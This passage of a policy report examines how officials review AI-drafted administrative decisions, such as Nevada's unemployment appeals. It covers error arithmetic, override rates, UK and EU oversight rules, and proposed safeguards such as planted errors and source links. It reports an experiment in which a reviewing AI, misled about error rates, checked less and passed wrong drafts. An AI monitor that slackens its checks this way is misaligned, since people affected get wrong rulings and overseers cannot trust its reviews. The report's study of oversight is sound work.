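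A person therefore considers the successful candidates but not the rejected ones, who are more likely to want reasons. The employer might also tell a rejected candidate in good faith that a manager reviews all applications, because that is the company's policy. The ICO expects employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about each candidate or to apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

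### Nevada's five-minute rulings

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. In August 2024 the state approved a contract with Google for an AI tool that would draft the ruling from the hearing transcript and documents for the referee to check (Fortune, 2024). Officials said the work took an average of three hours and the AI could do it in five minutes (The Nevada Independent). A critic replied that the state would save that much time only if the review was "very cursory" (Windows Central, *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*).

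The state's estimates of the review time have since grown. In May 2025 an official said that a referee could spend another three to five minutes rechecking the draft (Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025)). By March 2026 a spokesperson said that review could add 10 to 30 minutes (The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*). The simplest rulings take about ten minutes without AI, so the tool could make those slower. It might still save hours on complicated appeals, but referees also need the most time to find mistakes in those.

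In 2025 the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation entered the tool for an award. Its entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), described a "successful implementation" that had cut decision times by up to 75 per cent. But in March 2026 the department was still planning to start using the tool in the coming weeks, because accuracy problems had delayed it. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to take information from all the documents. The department's director said both problems had been fixed, but that teaching the AI to rule accurately was taking much longer than expected.

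The department does not appear to have published any results from live appeals since then, so nobody outside it can say how much time the tool saves or how often referees change a draft.

Referees will probably need some determination to disagree with the draft. According to a report that Pasquale quotes, a referee who accepts the draft signs it, while one who disagrees must revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Investigating is a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but it makes disagreeing more trouble than signing. Pasquale also quotes experts who warn that a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. If the referee misses a factual error, the claimant may not get another chance to correct it.

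### Errors left in 1,000 drafts

Nevada's contract requires state workers to agree that at least 90 per cent of the tool's decisions are correct. That standard would allow 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000, not counting errors that the state workers themselves failed to notice. How many wrong rulings reach claimants depends on the referees:

wrong decisions = 1,000 × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s]

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the catch rate, and s is the share of correct drafts that reviewers wrongly change. The table assumes that reviewers fix every error they catch and that s is 2 per cent.

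| AI error rate | Wrong drafts | Missed if reviewers catch 30% | Missed if they catch 60% | Missed if they catch 90% | Correct drafts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 140 | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 18 |
| 5% | 50 | 35 | 20 | 5 | 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20 |

These examples assume 1,000 drafts and reviewers who make 2 per cent of the correct ones wrong. If the error rate is 10 per cent and reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, they miss 40 and create 18, so 58 wrong decisions go out instead of 100. If the error rate is 1 per cent, reviewers who catch nine errors out of ten still raise the total from 10 to about 21, because they miss one error and create about 20. Review reduces the total only if the error rate e is greater than s / (c + s), where c is the share of errors caught and s is the share of correct drafts made wrong. When s is 2 per cent,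 that threshold is about 2 per cent for a 90 per cent catch rate and about 6 per cent for a 30 per cent catch rate.

The dermatologists' results fit the same formula. Per 1,000 decisions, CORA alone would have made 125 mistakes. The doctors failed to correct 83 of these and got another 91 decisions wrong that CORA had got right. Their total of 174 mistakes was still far lower than the 292 they made without help.

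These totals give every error the same weight. A reviewer who introduces a few minor errors but prevents one wrongful deportation may well be worth having.

The catch rate in the table is also fixed, but reviewers probably check less as they come to trust a system. If the AI's error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent and the catch rate drops from 60 to 20 per cent, reviewers still miss 40 errors per 1,000 drafts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which reviewers weigh the time spent checking against the consequences of a mistake. As the AI improves, they check less, so the same number of errors gets through until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

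Lijo also ran an experiment in which one AI checked another's drafts, each containing nine figures. When Lijo told the reviewing AI that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of drafts, instead of none. People may behave differently, but any office that plans to use a second model as the reviewer could face the same problem.

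### What a low override rate can hide

Managers can easily count how often reviewers change a draft, but a low number does not show that few errors get through. Suppose two offices each process 1,000 drafts, and their reviewers never change a correct one. In the first, the AI makes 10 errors and careful reviewers catch 9. In the second, the AI makes 100 errors and inattentive reviewers also catch 9. Both offices have an override rate of 0.9 per cent, but the first sends out 1 wrong decision and the second sends out 91.

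The Los Angeles court failed to reject defective requests even before it had any AI. It had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The rejection rate alone would have suggested that the debt collectors' paperwork had no serious defects.

A high override rate is not a reliable sign of careful review either. The recruiters and bankers in the European experiment often disagreed with the AI but did not prevent discrimination.

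To tell the two offices apart, somebody has to re-examine drafts that the reviewers approved. This takes a lot of work if errors are rare. By the formula Lijo uses, an office that wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its approved decisions are wrong would have to check about 300 at random and find no errors.

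## Proposals for sign-off that tests the reasons

An office that re-examines 300 approved decisions may learn that its reviewers miss too many errors, but only after it has sent the letters. Regulators, courts and researchers have also proposed ways to make reviewers notice a bad draft before they sign it. The legal standards set a minimum, but they describe who the reviewer must be in more detail than how to review a draft.

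### Britain's test for meaningful involvement

British data protection law treats a decision as automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, explains what the human has to do. He or she must:

- review the decision before it affects anyone, while the result can still change
- have the authority and discretion to change it
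- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

This applies to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either. The ICO also expects organisations to keep a record of what the human did.

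In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful, but the case is easy because the manager only has to check arrival times. The guidance gives no comparable example of an official reviewing a long benefit file and a persuasive draft. A trained official with full authority could skim the file, agree with the draft and plausibly claim to have met every criterion.

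Meeting the test also has the awkward side effect of removing a safeguard. Leiu (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making* that people subject to a significant automated decision must receive information about their own result, including the specific factors that influenced it. If an official is meaningfully involved, this requirement no longer applies, and the person has to rely on any other duty the official has to give reasons.

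The guidance does not appear to be final. The ICO (2026) consulted on it until 29 May. Arnold & Porter (*The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026) expected a final version in the summer, but in July the ICO said it would come in winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its work on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice should follow in 2027. According to Arnold & Porter, courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which would give it more weight than the guidance.

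### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the developer of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

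Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, follow the developer's instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the system makes or assists decisions about people, the organisation must tell them that it is using the system.

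Both articles apply from December 2027 to the uses on the Act's high-risk list, which include deciding eligibility for public benefits. The Act generally exempts a system that only improves the result of work a person has already completed, unless the system profiles people. A department might use that exemption for a model that only writes up officials' decisions.

Article 14 mostly concerns what a reviewer can do. An official who has an override button and knows about automation bias can still approve every draft. In the European recruitment experiment, warning people that the AI could lead them to discriminate made no visible difference, so awareness alone is unlikely to be enough.

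### Forming a view before reading the draft

Suppose Owen, who has arthritis, claims a benefit for people who cannot walk 100 metres on most days. He walked 150 metres at an assessment in June, but his physiotherapist has written that he can walk that far on only about two days a week. A language model drafts a refusal that relies on the assessment, leaves out the physiotherapist's letter and adds that Owen walks to the shops every day, a claim that appears nowhere in the file.

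To prevent anchoring, the office could hide the draft until the official has read the file and recorded a provisional decision. Britain's audit regulator suggests something similar to auditors, and Quebec's checklist for judges includes confirming that they kept a record of their earlier thinking.

FBI examiners must now document the fingerprint from a crime scene before they look at a suspect's. The FBI adopted this order of work after its examiners wrongly matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that they had partly worked backwards from Mayfield's print, seeing features in the unclear Madrid print because they had already seen them in his.

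Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with AI in 2021 by asking 199 people to choose substitutes for ingredients in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Three designs that forced people to think, including one that made them answer before they saw the suggestion, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance the most.

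Requiring officials to read the file brings back much of the work that the AI was supposed to save. People may also stick to a wrong first answer, as some of the dermatologists did when CORA was right. Officials should therefore be free to change their provisional decisions, as long as they record why.

### Checking the facts and writing the decisive reason

A drafting system could link every factual statement to a page in the file. The sentence about the shops would have no valid link, so the official would delete it. The Los Angeles court's tool, which made law students faster and more accurate, does something similar by quoting the passages it relies on. Software can add the links easily, but someone still has to open them, and ten links at 30 seconds each take five minutes.

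Links would not help with the physiotherapist's letter, because the draft never mentions it. The software could partly fix this by listing the documents that the draft does not cite. A link can also lead to a real passage that does not justify the conclusion. For example, the June assessment does not show what Owen can do on most days.

A lighter version of Quebec's rule for judges would let a model draft the background and the legal test, but require the official to write the decisive reason. In Owen's case, the official would have to explain why one assessment outweighs the physiotherapist's letter, and might find that there is no good explanation. This should take only a few minutes. The proposal relies on the argument in *Baker* that writing reasons makes people think, but there is little direct evidence that writing the decisive reason helps someone who is reviewing an AI draft. The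 official could also paraphrase the draft or ask another chatbot for the sentence, and a reader of the letter could not tell.

Sign-off could also require the official to write down the losing side's best point and answer it. English planning law already calls for reasons that cover the main disputed issues, and audit standards require auditors to document how they dealt with contrary information. Similar exercises have reduced bias in other settings. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research about it. Telling them to imagine that each study had reached the opposite result reduced their bias more than telling them to be fair. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues suggested a price for a used car to car experts, then asked them to value it. The suggestion had less influence on experts who first considered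 why it might be wrong.

Requiring officials to answer the claimant's best point is the most likely of these measures to make them deal with the physiotherapist's letter. But claimants without lawyers often don't make their best point, so the official has to look for it, and an official who wants to finish quickly can choose a weak point instead.

### Measuring how many errors reviewers notice

Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. An office could similarly test its reviewers by adding deliberate errors to some drafts. One reason is that people often miss things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

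Planted errors also allow an office to estimate how many genuine errors its reviewers miss, a method that software testers have used for decades. If c is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch:

genuine errors missed = genuine errors found × (1 − c) / c

Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, so c is 0.7, and find 35 genuine ones. They have probably missed about 15 more. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent, so they might have missed as few as 5 genuine errors or as many as 41. An office that caught 140 of 200 planted errors could narrow the range to between 63 and 76 per cent. The results are therefore better for judging a team than for disciplining an individual.

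The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. It is easy to plant an invented trip to the shops, but much harder to write a draft that subtly undervalues a physiotherapist's opinion. Staff may resent the tests, and the office must make sure a planted refusal never reaches a claimant.

Re-examining a random sample of signed decisions avoids the problem of artificial errors. American states already do this for initial decisions on unemployment benefits, with investigators checking samples of paid and refused claims under a federal programme. Samaha doubted that audits could detect whether officials had really thought, but a re-examination only has to establish whether the decision and its reasons were right. It works best if the second official decides the case before seeing the first decision. Re-examination takes staff time and involves delay, and most people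 with a wrong decision will not be in the sample. The ICO's objection to spot checks applies here too, so sampling can measure the quality of individual reviews but cannot replace them.

### Giving reviewers enough time

A limit on how many cases one person may sign in a day would put pressure on an office to appoint the extra deciders that Pasquale wants. American laboratories have such a limit for cervical smear tests. In the 1980s, newspapers reported that some laboratories were rushing staff through slides and missing cancers. Federal rules now allow one person to examine at most 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, and require a second person to check at least 10 per cent of the negative results.

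A limit would have made Cigna's alleged 1.2-second refusals impossible, but it would not make officials read carefully, since they could sign ten files in ten minutes and spend the rest of the day on something else. The main drawback is that the government would have to pay for more staff or let the queue grow. For Owen, a longer queue could mean months without money, so it makes sense to limit refusals and leave straightforward approvals alone.

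### Keeping drafts and disclosing AI use

A saved record of the prompt, the draft and the official's edits could show Owen's lawyer that the physiotherapist's letter was never given to the model, or that an official had asked only for reasons to refuse. The ICO and the AI Act both call for records, though the Act's logs may not include the official's edits. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could expire before an appeal is over, so an office should keep the record until nobody can challenge the decision.

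Records have been valuable in court, as in the Australian visa cancellations and the case of Judge Wingate's two orders. Logs are cheap to store, but a lawyer or judge has to spend time reading them. Officials who know that others may read their edits might also change a few words in each draft to look as if they had worked on it, or do their thinking somewhere the software does not record it. Chief Justice Gibbs had the same worry about candour in *Osmond*.

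Disclosing the use of AI takes even less work. But a general notice like the one in Adé's letter would not help Owen much unless it also stated that a model had drafted the refusal and which documents the model was given.

Officials have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in 2025 that, in 13 experiments, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. If disclosure is voluntary, the most honest officials will be the ones who lose people's trust, so all officials should have to disclose.

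### Making the signer personally liable

Lawyers can be fined for filing fabricated citations, and audit partners can be fined or banned. In principle, an official who signs a bad AI draft could face similar penalties. There is some evidence that accountability makes people more careful. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from trusting the aid.

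The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An official with four minutes per file and a manager who questions every disagreement would be a moral crumple zone.

Liability could even make officials more likely to accept drafts if they expect less blame for following the system, as Albright suggested of judges in Kentucky. Paying Owen against the system's advice would then be riskier for the official. Penalties are fairer when the official had the file, enough time and real freedom to disagree, but signed without looking. If the official lacked any of these three, the organisation should answer for the mistake.

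### Szot's standard of algorithmic justification

In *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making*, the Polish legal scholar Adam Szot (2025) proposes a minimum standard that focuses on the system, whereas the measures above all concern the reviewer or the individual decision. An authority that relied on a high-risk AI system would have to put an "Algorithm Card" in the case file. The card would state the system's purpose and scope, the data it used, the general logic of its decisions, its version number, and basic performance measures such as its error rate.

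A checklist would determine who receives what information. The person affected would receive what they need to understand and challenge the decision, such as which factors had the greatest influence, both before the decision and again in the reasons. A court would also receive measures of the system's quality and information about possible bias. The judges would ask, without inspecting the code, whether the authority was justified in using the system, whether the data were correct and complete, and whether the authority had lawfully connected the output to its decision.

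Most importantly, the authority would bear the burden of proving that the system was lawful, suitable, reliable and non-discriminatory. The standard of proof would be higher for more automated and complex processes. Szot wants Poland to amend its Administrative Procedure Code, but argues that courts could already treat a missing card as a serious procedural flaw. Under that approach, Mehrara would not have needed to prove what Chinook had done to her file.

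Szot supports the proposal with legal analysis and a comparison of Poland, the Netherlands, Estonia and Finland. A 2023 report by Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the government bodies it examined lacked full documentation of their algorithms and ways to check that the algorithms worked correctly. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but nobody has tested whether cards lead to better decisions or more successful appeals. Writing a card takes little work per case because one card can serve thousands of files, but that also means the card in Owen's file would be the same as everyone else's and would not mention his physiotherapist. The list of influential factors would be specific to him, but it might not be faithful if a language model supplied it. The authority would have to test it, for example by running Owen's file again without the assessment.

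### Law reform in England and Wales and in New Zealand

The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions by public bodies in England and Wales. The commission, which advises the government on law reform, considers this arguably the biggest current challenge in public law. Basic questions remain open, such as whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to perform a particular statutory function. The commission plans to start with a scoping phase to identify the important systems and the legal barriers they face, and then to work on solutions with particular departments. The project could end in a general legal framework, separate reforms for certain departments or a guide to best practice.

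A second project will examine the internal reviews that public bodies carry out before a case reaches a tribunal. These reviews settle far more benefit, immigration and tax disputes than the courts do. One aim is for public bodies to learn from the decisions that tribunals overturn. This would help an office find out what its AI drafts get wrong.

New Zealand's justice minister has asked for a similar review. The New Zealand Law Commission's announcement of 21 April, *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), said that the country had no overarching law, standards or guidance on the subject and that agencies handled the legal risks separately. The Commission expected work to begin around the middle of the year and now lists the review as in progress.

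Both commissions define automated decision-making broadly enough to include systems that assist a human decision-maker. They could therefore address cases where an official signs an AI draft, including those that British data protection law leaves out because the official is meaningfully involved.

### Which failures each proposal addresses

Owen's draft contains an invented fact and fails to address evidence. If an official had decided to refuse him before asking for the draft, its reasons could also be after-the-fact justifications. If the official signed it without reading it, inattentive approval would be a further problem. Few of the proposals have been tested on AI-drafted reasons, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on how each proposal works.

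| Proposal | Invented facts | Ignored evidence | After-the-fact reasons | Inattentive approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional view first | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Links to sources | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Writing the decisive reason | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Answering the best point | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Planted errors | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Re-examining a sample | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
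| Limit on cases | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Drafts and edit logs | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Disclosing AI use | No | No | Partly | No |
| Personal liability | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Szot's card and checklist | No | Partly | Partly | No |

After-the-fact reasons are the hardest to prevent, because even a log cannot show what the official already had in mind. It helps if the official records a provisional view, with their own reason for it, before the model generates a better reason.

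### A procedure for refusing a benefit

A benefits office could combine several of these proposals. The times below are estimates for a file of about 40 pages.

| Step | Minutes | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the claim and the evidence while the software hides the draft | 12 | Indirect, from experiments on the order in which people see advice |
| 2. Record a provisional decision and the main reason for it | 3 | Some, from experiments on other tasks |
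| 3. Open the draft, check each linked fact and delete any without a source | 6 | Good for facts that a passage in the file can settle |
| 4. Look at the documents the draft does not cite | 3 | None directly |
| 5. Write down the claimant's best point and answer it | 5 | Some, from experiments on other tasks |
| 6. Decide, write the decisive reason and explain any change from step 2 | 5 | Little, and none directly on AI drafts |
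| 7. Sign, while the software saves the drafts and edits and adds a specific notice about AI | 1 | None that it makes decisions more accurate |

The total is 35 minutes, so an official with six hours a day for this work could sign at most ten refusals. The official should be able to decide to pay the claim at any point without further approval. In Nevada, when a referee disagrees with the draft, an investigation follows. Under this proposal, the office would investigate the draft later, without delaying the payment or asking the official to defend it.

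In Owen's case, the official would read the physiotherapist's letter in step 1 and probably decide to pay him in step 2. If the official still leaned towards refusal, step 3 would remove the trips to the shops and step 5 would require an answer to the letter.

If each of these reviews took 35 minutes, reviewing 10,000 refusals would take about 5,800 hours. At the same pace, re-examining 300 signed refusals and reviewing 200 extra drafts with planted errors would add about 290 hours, or 5 per cent, not counting the time needed to write the errors.

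Steps 4, 6 and 7 have the weakest support, and the whole procedure is untested. An office could test it by randomly assigning some draft refusals to the seven steps and others to an ordinary 15-minute review. Experienced officials would redecide a sample of cases from each group without seeing the drafts or the earlier decisions. If the shorter review produced no more wrong refusals, the office could drop the extra steps and use the 20 minutes saved to shorten the queue.
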